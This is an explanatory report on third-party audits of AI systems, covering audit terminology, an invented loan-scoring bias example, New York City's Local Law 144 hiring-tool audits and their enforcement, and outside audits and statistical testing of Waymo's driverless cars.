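# Third-party audits of AI systems: what they do for trust, risk and reputation

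## What a third-party audit is and what it is meant to achieve

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of both the maker and the buyer examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The practice is much older than AI. Accountants audit company books, laboratories test consumer products, and outside inspectors examine aircraft and food. Some laws now require audits of AI systems, and some companies buy them voluntarily. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, describes further proposals from industry and lawmakers. They range from compulsory audits for particular uses, through private verifiers who certify models, to a government body that approves systems before release.

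The terms used for AI audits are not settled. EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper that the audit firm wrote with two accountancy bodies, notes that policy texts at times use "assurance", "certification", "conformity assessment" and several other terms interchangeably. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A software firm, Larch, makes a program that gives every loan applicant a score. A bank buys the program and lends to anyone who scores above a cut-off.

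### Who examines whom

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts assessments by who carries them out. Larch's check of its own program is a first-party assessment. If the bank examines the program before buying it, the assessment is second-party, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. An assessment is third-party if the laboratory that carries it out is independent of Larch and has no user's interest in the program. If Larch hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, the work is still first-party.

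A laboratory that Larch pays can still qualify as independent under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires freedom from another organisation's control or authority but doesn't mention fees. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, use a stricter definition that classes a reviewer who has a contract with the auditee (the company whose system or practices the auditor examines) as a second party, so an audit that Larch buys could never count as third-party. They admit that the distinction is unclear in practice and that people call both kinds of audit "independent". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define third parties more broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Readers therefore learn little from the label "third-party" unless they also know who hired the auditor and who could dismiss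 it.

Larch knows its program better than any outsider will, so it needs a reason to bring one in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first is that people who build a system together come to share assumptions about it, and they cannot foresee everything it will do to others. The second is that a developer has conflicting incentives, because it competes on speed and market position but must also decide whether its own product is too risky to release. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. The European policy institute interface compares purely internal assessment to writing one's own test and then grading it, and asks why AI models should be exempt from the outside checks that EU law requires for syringes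 and boilers.

AI developers accept part of this. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, grants that outsiders bring independent methods and a fresh perspective, but supports using them only "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work. Developers have a point about knowledge, since insiders can see everything, though they also have a motive to overlook problems. Brundage and colleagues concede that outsiders often lack the access they need to judge the risk, so even an honest auditor who sees only what any customer sees may miss a fault.

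### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

All of these fall under conformity assessment, meaning any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, whoever carries it out. The definitions here follow ISO/IEC.

| Activity | What it consists of | Applied to Larch's program |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring one or more characteristics by a set procedure | A laboratory runs old loan applications through the program and counts the approvals |
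| Inspection | Examining the thing itself and judging whether it conforms, by detailed rules or professional judgement | An examiner visits the bank and checks that it runs the approved version and that staff can override a score |
| Audit | Gathering information and weighing it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor reads Larch's records, questions its staff, studies the test results and compares all of it with a written list |
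| Certification | A third party's written statement that something meets specified requirements, usually for a limited period | A certifier issues Larch a certificate |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition by an authoritative body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial | A national body examines the certifier and never looks at Larch |

If Larch writes the statement itself, the statement is a declaration, not a certificate. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and may repeat its checks to keep the certificate valid. Sales material tends to leave out ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

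Accreditation is also narrower than it sounds. It covers specific activities, and CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies, lists separate standards for laboratories, for inspection bodies, for those who certify management systems and for those who certify products. A body with accreditation to judge how Larch organises its work has not thereby shown that it can measure errors in credit scores. (EU product law has a further category, the notified body, which a member state designates to carry out third-party conformity assessment.)

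A third-party audit should produce assurance, which means justified confidence in a claim. People also use "assurance" for the work of producing that confidence, and a "level of assurance" is how much confidence the work supports.

### Five choices behind every result

An audit result means little unless readers know who the auditor was, what it examined and when, and what criterion and evidence it used. Suppose that on 2 March an independent laboratory runs version 4.1 of Larch's program on the records of 20,000 past borrowers, half of them men and half women. The scores would have led the bank to approve 8,000 of the men (80%) and 6,880 of the women (68.8%). An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so the women's ratio is 68.8 / 80 = 0.86. Larch and the laboratory had agreed on a minimum of 0.80, so the program passes.

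The same version of the program would have failed on the same records if the criterion had been that the rejection rates for creditworthy men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. In each group, 9,000 people in fact repaid their loans, and the program would have turned away 1,350 of those men (15%) and 2,430 of those women (27%). Both results are correct, so it matters who picks the criterion. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that, where suitable criteria are lacking, the party responsible for the system or the party that engages the auditor may choose them.

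What is audited matters as much. Version 4.1 may pass while the bank's lending as a whole fails, for instance if loan officers override low scores mostly for men. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one part as enough to judge the whole.

The laboratory's evidence is limited because its records contain only past borrowers. They leave out everyone the bank refused, who may be the people the program scores worst. The result would have been weaker still if Larch had run the program itself and given the laboratory a spreadsheet. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word.

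The auditor's identity affects how much anyone should trust the figure of 0.86. EY lists competence, objectivity and professional accountability as the qualities to look for in an auditor. A sensible bank would trust the figure less if it came from a sales department than if it came from a laboratory that loses nothing by reporting a bad result.

Dates are the easiest of the five to overlook. Larch may release version 4.2 in April, or a recession may change who applies for loans. EY warns that model drift, a change in a model's results over time, can leave an assessment outdated and misleading. For frontier systems, Brundage and colleagues think this can happen within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

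### Procedures and behaviour

An auditor can also examine Larch without running the program. In an audit of procedures, the auditor checks whether Larch has a policy on bias, whether someone is responsible for it, and whether the firm keeps records and follows up complaints. The criterion is often a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its product performs. In a test of behaviour, the auditor runs applications through the program and examines the scores it gives them.

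The answers can differ in either direction. Larch could keep perfect records and still sell a program that turns away 27% of creditworthy women, if its policy never set a limit on the gap. A competitor with no policy might have a program that happens to pass this year's test.

Testing gives direct knowledge, but only of the version and inputs tested. An audit of procedures also has some bearing on the next version, provided that good procedures tend to produce good systems. There is little proof that they do. Kim and colleagues, whose assessment method scores both process and outcomes, say they do not try to establish that one causes the other. They rely on the premise because it is widely accepted, and they note that checking it properly would take long-running studies across several fields. Until those studies are done, a clean audit of procedures is indirect evidence about behaviour, and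 its strength is a matter of judgement.

### Four claims for audits

Advocates of AI audits promise less bias, fewer failures, less legal exposure, more trust and a safer reputation. Each of these benefits depends on a series of events, and the auditor controls only some of them.

In the case of bias, the laboratory measures the gap between 15% and 27%, and the bank, a regulator or the public learns of it. Larch then retrains the program, or the bank changes how it uses the scores, and a second test confirms that the gap has narrowed. The step from disclosure to correction is the most likely to fail, because an auditor can seldom order a repair and somebody else must have a reason to make it. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) surveyed the goals that researchers, advocates and policymakers set for such assessments and found that nearly all rest on the assumption that findings will "somehow"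 move institutions to act, though ideas of how differ widely. Civil-society groups, whose stake is more political than commercial, want audits to expose harm and give regulators grounds for enforcement. According to Bogen, developers are more likely to see audits as a voluntary way to manage business risk.

Audits are meant to prevent failures by having an outsider find a fault before release, so that the maker can repair it before it hurts anyone. Brundage and colleagues add that a company that expects a review invests in safeguards earlier. The Frontier Model Forum describes how outsiders who rerun a developer's tests can find coding errors, or results that change sharply with small changes of wording. Outsiders can also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A set of questions about pathogens, for example, might measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of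 microbiology. Developers benefit from hearing of faults before their customers do, and from deciding when outsiders examine a system and how thoroughly. The weak point is the first step, finding the fault. No auditor can report what lies outside the scope, meaning the systems, risks, uses and dates that the audit covers. Even within the scope, the sample may be inadequate. If Larch's program misreads foreign-currency salaries and none of the 20,000 borrowers had one, the test will not reveal the error.

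The legal benefit of an audit, by contrast, arrives only after something has gone wrong. Suppose Larch commissions an audit and keeps the dated report. If a refused applicant later sues and the court accepts the report as evidence of reasonable care, the damages shrink or disappear. Nobody yet knows what courts will regard as careful use of frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit lets a company document its care in advance. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, an accounting firm's sales page, lists lower legal liability among the benefits of its service, next to shorter sales cycles. But the benefit depends on how the court treats the report, which may help the other side. If the bank read about a 12-point gap and did nothing, the applicant's lawyer can use the report to prove that the bank knew. A safe harbor, a legal rule that shields a company from some liability if it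 meets stated conditions, would make the protection more certain, but only a legislature can create one.

Insurers are also involved, because they take on part of the liability and want data from audits to set prices. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers a standard, audits against it, and insurance tied to the results, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an admiring profile by whyyoushouldjoin. Such a firm profits from demand for audits, but it also pays when an insured system fails, so it has more reason than most sellers of audits to want them to be strict.

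Accountants care most about the claim that audits build trust. Loan applicants cannot inspect Larch's program, and most banks lack the skill. If an auditor inspects it for them and publishes a conclusion they believe, careful makers win business that careless ones lose. Without such a signal, Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection, since a careless maker can make the same promises at lower cost. But the signal is informative only if it is harder to earn with a bad product than with a good one. Once any maker can get a certificate by choosing a lenient criterion or a friendly auditor, the bank learns nothing from it. Readers may also assume that even an honest certificate covers more than it does. Financial auditors have long faced this "expectations gap", because the public supposes that an audit rules out fraud when the auditors agreed to do less than that.

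The National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* quotes an expert at CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, who says that confidence in AI is essential to reducing the risk of financial loss, penalties and damage to reputation. The article then presents independent assurance, which accountants sell, as one of the best ways to build that confidence. Sibayan (2025), in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*, reports that CPA Canada and its American counterpart have identified openings for accountants to lead such work, and CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* covers KPMG's entry into the market. The claim that assurance builds confidence may be true, but it needs support from people who don't sell the service.

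### The counterclaim

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Larch example shows how this could happen. Larch proposes the impact ratio as the only criterion, and the laboratory truthfully confirms 0.86. Larch puts the certificate on its website, the bank drops its own checks because an expert has already looked, and a regulator with too few staff turns its attention to firms without a certificate. The program now gets less scrutiny than it did before the audit, even though nobody has lied.

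Supporters of audits largely accept this. Brundage and colleagues worry about "compliance theater" and about companies that shop for favourable auditors. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The disagreement is mostly over whether such protections will exist in practice and, when they don't, who chooses the object, the criterion and the auditor. This matters because the four benefits go to different people. Larch can win a sale or soften a lawsuit with a certificate that others believe, even if the program never changes, but the women whom the program wrongly turns away gain only if somebody finds the gap and closes it.

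## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023. Employers must publish the results, which gives outsiders a rare chance to check whether audits reduce bias.

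### What the law requires

The law covers software that produces a score, classification, recommendation or similarly simple output, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision. For example, a firm that gives a program's résumé score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit. A firm that uses the same program but reverses the weights doesn't need one, as long as it never uses the score to overrule the interviewer.

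Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge the decision. The wording was contentious from the start. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry wanted.

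A tool needs an audit even if it only makes an early cut among applicants. But employers don't need an audit for software they use to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law therefore protects people only once they have applied.

An auditor counts as independent if it has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it may not be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer usually commissions the audit, though a vendor may commission one of its own product and offer the audit to customers. The definition of independence does not mention the auditor's fee. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen use a stricter definition of third-party audits that excludes reviewers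 under contract to the auditee, and most of these audits would not meet it.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before the tool assesses them, and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool considers. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

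The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The auditor calculates a selection rate if the tool picks people or sorts them into classes, and a scoring rate if it gives them scores. The auditor then uses that rate to calculate an impact ratio.

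- Selection rate = members of the group who move forward (or receive a given classification) ÷ all members of the group who applied
- Scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all members of the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for each racial and ethnic group, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, a résumé screener advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

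The selection rate measures an outcome for applicants, but the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median, may not, because few employers interview everyone above the median. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a job with 200 interview places, about 1,000 applicants will score above the median, but at most 200 can be interviewed.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
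|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Score above the median | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Score in the top 200 and get an interview | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) | 0.67 |

This can happen when men's scores are more spread out than women's, with more men near the top and more near the bottom. The auditor correctly reports a ratio of 1.0 even though women are a third less likely than men to get an interview. A tool can also look biased at the median but treat the groups alike at the cut-off. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the choice of the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend that auditors measure disparities along the whole range of scores. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may add the ratio at the real cut-off, but an employer that wants a cheap report with good results has no reason to ask for it.

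### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 has complied once it publishes the figure and sends its notices, and it may keep using the tool. The department states that the law requires no specific action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

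The figure of 0.8 in most discussions of these audits comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines. Under this rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has an adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency in this field, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to explain a ratio of 0.67, and a ratio of 0.85 doesn't protect an employer that discriminates in some other way.

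Impact ratios for small groups are also weak evidence about a tool, because one person's score can change them substantially. The city's example of a scoring tool includes 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median, and their impact ratio is 0.33. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44.

Even so, employers care whether their ratios reach 0.8. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. A published ratio of 0.7 can help a rejected applicant's lawyer, and Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbor to employers that publish audits under a local law. An employer with a poor result must therefore either publish evidence that could be used against it or withhold the audit and risk a fine that it may never receive.

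### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job-seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell University's graduates and large internship providers, so professional jobs are over-represented and the sample is not a cross-section of the city's employers.

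They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

An employer with no posted audit may still be complying with the law, so the count doesn't show that some 95% of employers were breaking it. The employer may use no automated tool, may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is outside the law, or may have posted the audit on a page that the students missed. Less innocently, it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor while the tool runs, or may have seen the results and decided to keep them private. A missing notice has one more lawful explanation, which is that the employer sends notices by post or email. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and nobody can calculate a rate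 of violation without knowing how many employers the law applies to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports below 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubt that almost all the tools in use were that fair. They suggest that employers may be more willing to post favourable audits or that some measurements are wrong.

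Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, later assembled a larger collection. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, and about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies had one. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding by Wright and colleagues, who counted ratios rather than audits. An average report in their sample held about 30 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

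A more serious problem is that applicants often don't state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* members of a group applied and *s* of them were selected, and there are *x* more applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate is between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

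The city's résumé example mentions 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool advanced all 250, the ratio would rise to 1.27. These are extreme cases, and Gerchick and colleagues say the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants' mix of groups resembles that of the known ones.

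Some audits had little connection with real hiring. An employer without enough historical data may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. The city sets no standards for test data, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The rule also lets an employer rely on an audit of data pooled from many employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Each employer's share of the data need not be disclosed. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers posting what looked like the same results, nearly always for tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. Readers of such a report cannot tell how the tool treats applicants at the company that posted it.

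### How auditors got their data

Auditors had many of the same complaints. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors in the group liked the spirit of the law but thought it was a weak auditing mechanism.

The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and has no obligation to the auditor. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive records, and their non-disclosure agreements with employers also made access harder. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said that getting the data took some aggression.

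Other clients had no data on applicants' race or sex. Some had avoided collecting it because it was sensitive, and then argued that a company without such data could not be biased. The department forbids auditors to infer this data, but interviewees said that people still guessed race and sex from applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

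Even with good records, someone has to choose which ones go into the audit. The city allows an employer to limit the data to a particular period or region if the summary explains why. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) find the same latitude throughout the rules, which largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The result therefore depends a good deal on the auditor's conscience, which makes independence more important than the law's short definition suggests.

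The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Many of them audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some sold advice on fixing the tool along with the audit, while others thought an auditor must never give advice. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Employers did some of the first audits themselves, reasoning that a different department was independent enough. This seems to conflict with the rule, which excludes anyone employed by the company that uses the tool.

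In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list similar problems with metrics, demographic coverage and the reliability of data. They work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that built software to run the law's tests. The firm has first-hand experience of these problems, but it would also gain if other cities required broader audits.

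### What the ratios leave out

The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability, age, pregnancy or religion. A tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment could shut out people who have been seriously ill and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a maker of hiring software, alleges discrimination on grounds including age, which an audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for.

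The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the score has anything to do with the job. The city's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and the audit it describes checks only how the ratings are distributed across groups. Given enough applicants, a program that gave everyone a random number would do very well on this test, even though it would be useless and unfair to every qualified person it turned away. Because the ratios don't measure whether the right people get through, they would miss a gap like the one between creditworthy men and women in the Larch example.

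The audit also covers only the tool, so the published ratio does not account for recruiters who overrule its scores, or for a second program later in the hiring process that makes the first program's even results uneven.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

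Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the issues involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) All 32 companies in the review came from lists of employers that had published audits, so it did not cover employers that had published nothing, which are the larger uncertainty.

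For those employers the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 information line by calling with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Better handling of calls would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who get no notice are unlikely to complain about a program they have no way of knowing was used.

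The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak defence, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, technical help from the city's technology office and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

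Sources disagree about whether the law permits more active enforcement. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients from November. The commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had been in the post for ten months. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes an AI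 strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The bigger budget addresses the department's complaint about resources. It will matter for Local Law 144 if the department spends some of it looking for employers that have posted nothing, which it declined to do in 2025.

### Whether bias fell

None of these studies shows that bias in hiring fell. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

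Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from one year to the next and found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Almost all the successors used the same auditor as before. Some appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first audit, others used newer data, and some mixed the two. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether the vendor had changed the tool between audits. A ratio that rises from 0.75 to 0.85 could therefore reflect a repaired tool, a different pool of applicants or a more favorable selection of records. Some employers and auditors also posted the new audit at the old web address, which removed the earlier figures from public view.

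There is some evidence of smaller effects. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law had made clients think about responsible use of AI and write down how their systems worked. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. This might have helped applicants or harmed them. People now make the decisions the tools used to make, and they can be biased too, but no law requires the employer to publish impact ratios for those decisions.

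The law's sponsors expected applicants to read the audits and avoid biased employers, which would lead employers to demand fairer tools. But the students often failed to find an audit or a notice in half an hour of searching, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports had enough explanation to guide an applicant's decision. The law has no other way to make tools fairer if publicity fails, because it does not require anyone to fix a tool with a bad ratio.

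New York's experience therefore offers little support for the claim that audits reduce bias, but it is also a weak test of that claim, because the city never tried audits with a pass mark, a requirement to fix tools that fail, and an agency that looked for violators. Such audits might do better. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that every audit state the tool's version and the dates of its data. These changes would let researchers track a tool from year to year and see whether its treatment of applicants had improved, though they would not by themselves make any tool fairer.

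## Driverless cars and the limits of testing for rare failures

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. An outside auditor has examined parts of its safety program, and regulators, schools and police keep records of what its cars do on the road. That makes Waymo a useful test of the claim that outside assessment prevents failures, but a difficult one, because a serious driving failure may occur once in millions of miles. New York's auditors, by contrast, could calculate an impact ratio from a few hundred job applicants.

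### Safety cases

Waymo justifies putting its cars on the road with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check. On its safety data page, Waymo states its broad claim as the absence of unreasonable risk. Its staff break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria, and assess the claims and evidence before deployment.

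One branch of such an argument might look like this (the example is invented):

- Claim: the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm.
- Acceptance criterion: fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters.
- Evidence: simulated encounters, runs past a real bus on a closed course, and records from the road.
- Assumptions: simulated buses behave like real ones, and the cars on the road run the software that Waymo tested.

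An auditor can examine the argument in a safety case, asking whether there is a claim for each known hazard, whether the evidence is strong enough, and whether anyone has checked the assumptions. Alternatively, the auditor can examine only how the company writes its safety cases, including who drafts and approves claims and what happens to unfavourable evidence.

### What the auditor examined

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited three parts of Waymo's program. Waymo (2024) announced the first result and Waymo (2025) the other two. Two of the audit criteria come from the AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicles.

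| Program | Criterion | What TÜV SÜD did |
|---|---|---|
| Work with police and other first responders (December 2024) | Industry best practices | Reviewed the program and took part in closed-course tests |
| Safety cases (November 2025) | AVSC best practice for assessing safety cases, and the international standard ISO 15026-2 | Read policies, interviewed staff and checked that they applied the policies |
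| Remote assistance, in which a car asks a person for information (November 2025) | AVSC best practice on remote assistance | Reviewed training and practice, and spent several days on site |

Waymo met the criteria each time. Only the first-responder review seems to have tested how the cars drive. It tested whether the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024).

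Waymo's 2025 announcement describes an audit of procedures, although it does not list exclusions. It does not mention TÜV SÜD testing a software release, rerunning Waymo's simulations or judging whether the cars were safe enough. TÜV SÜD's director of mobility refers in the announcement to "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". Waymo claims much more when it says the audit verifies "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence".

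The criteria also came from the industry. Waymo's head of safety best practices said in 2024 that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". Meeting a standard is less impressive when a company helped to shape it, though in a young field it may be hard to find people who know enough to write a standard and don't work for the companies it covers. The announcement doesn't give the auditor's fee.

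### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor wants to check that a driverless car meets an invented criterion of fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters with a school bus. Let *p* be the chance that the car fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance that the car completes *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

After *n* clean trials, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

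(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the auditor needs 3 ÷ 0.0001, or about 30,000, trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the car fails once, the total rises to about 47,000, and if it fails twice, to about 63,000.

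Small tests can therefore miss rare failures. A car that fails once in every 1,000 encounters, ten times the permitted rate, will complete 100 trials without a fault about 90% of the time. An auditor who sees 100 clean trials can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

Exposing a bad driver takes much less testing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It had six of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A system that poor has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 miles without a crash. The tests also found previously unknown dangerous situations. These results are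 not evidence about Waymo's software, but they show that outsiders can test how a system drives and find faults before it is deployed.

### The miles needed and the miles driven

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet that drove this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

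Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet twice as safe would average one and a half and have only a 22% chance of causing none. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so Waymo was adding nearly 4 million a week and should have passed 275 million in July. Mileage alone doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires a record free of deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

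The evidence is much stronger for less rare events. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while average human drivers on comparable streets would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. Waymo did this analysis itself, but federal rules require it to report such crashes, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

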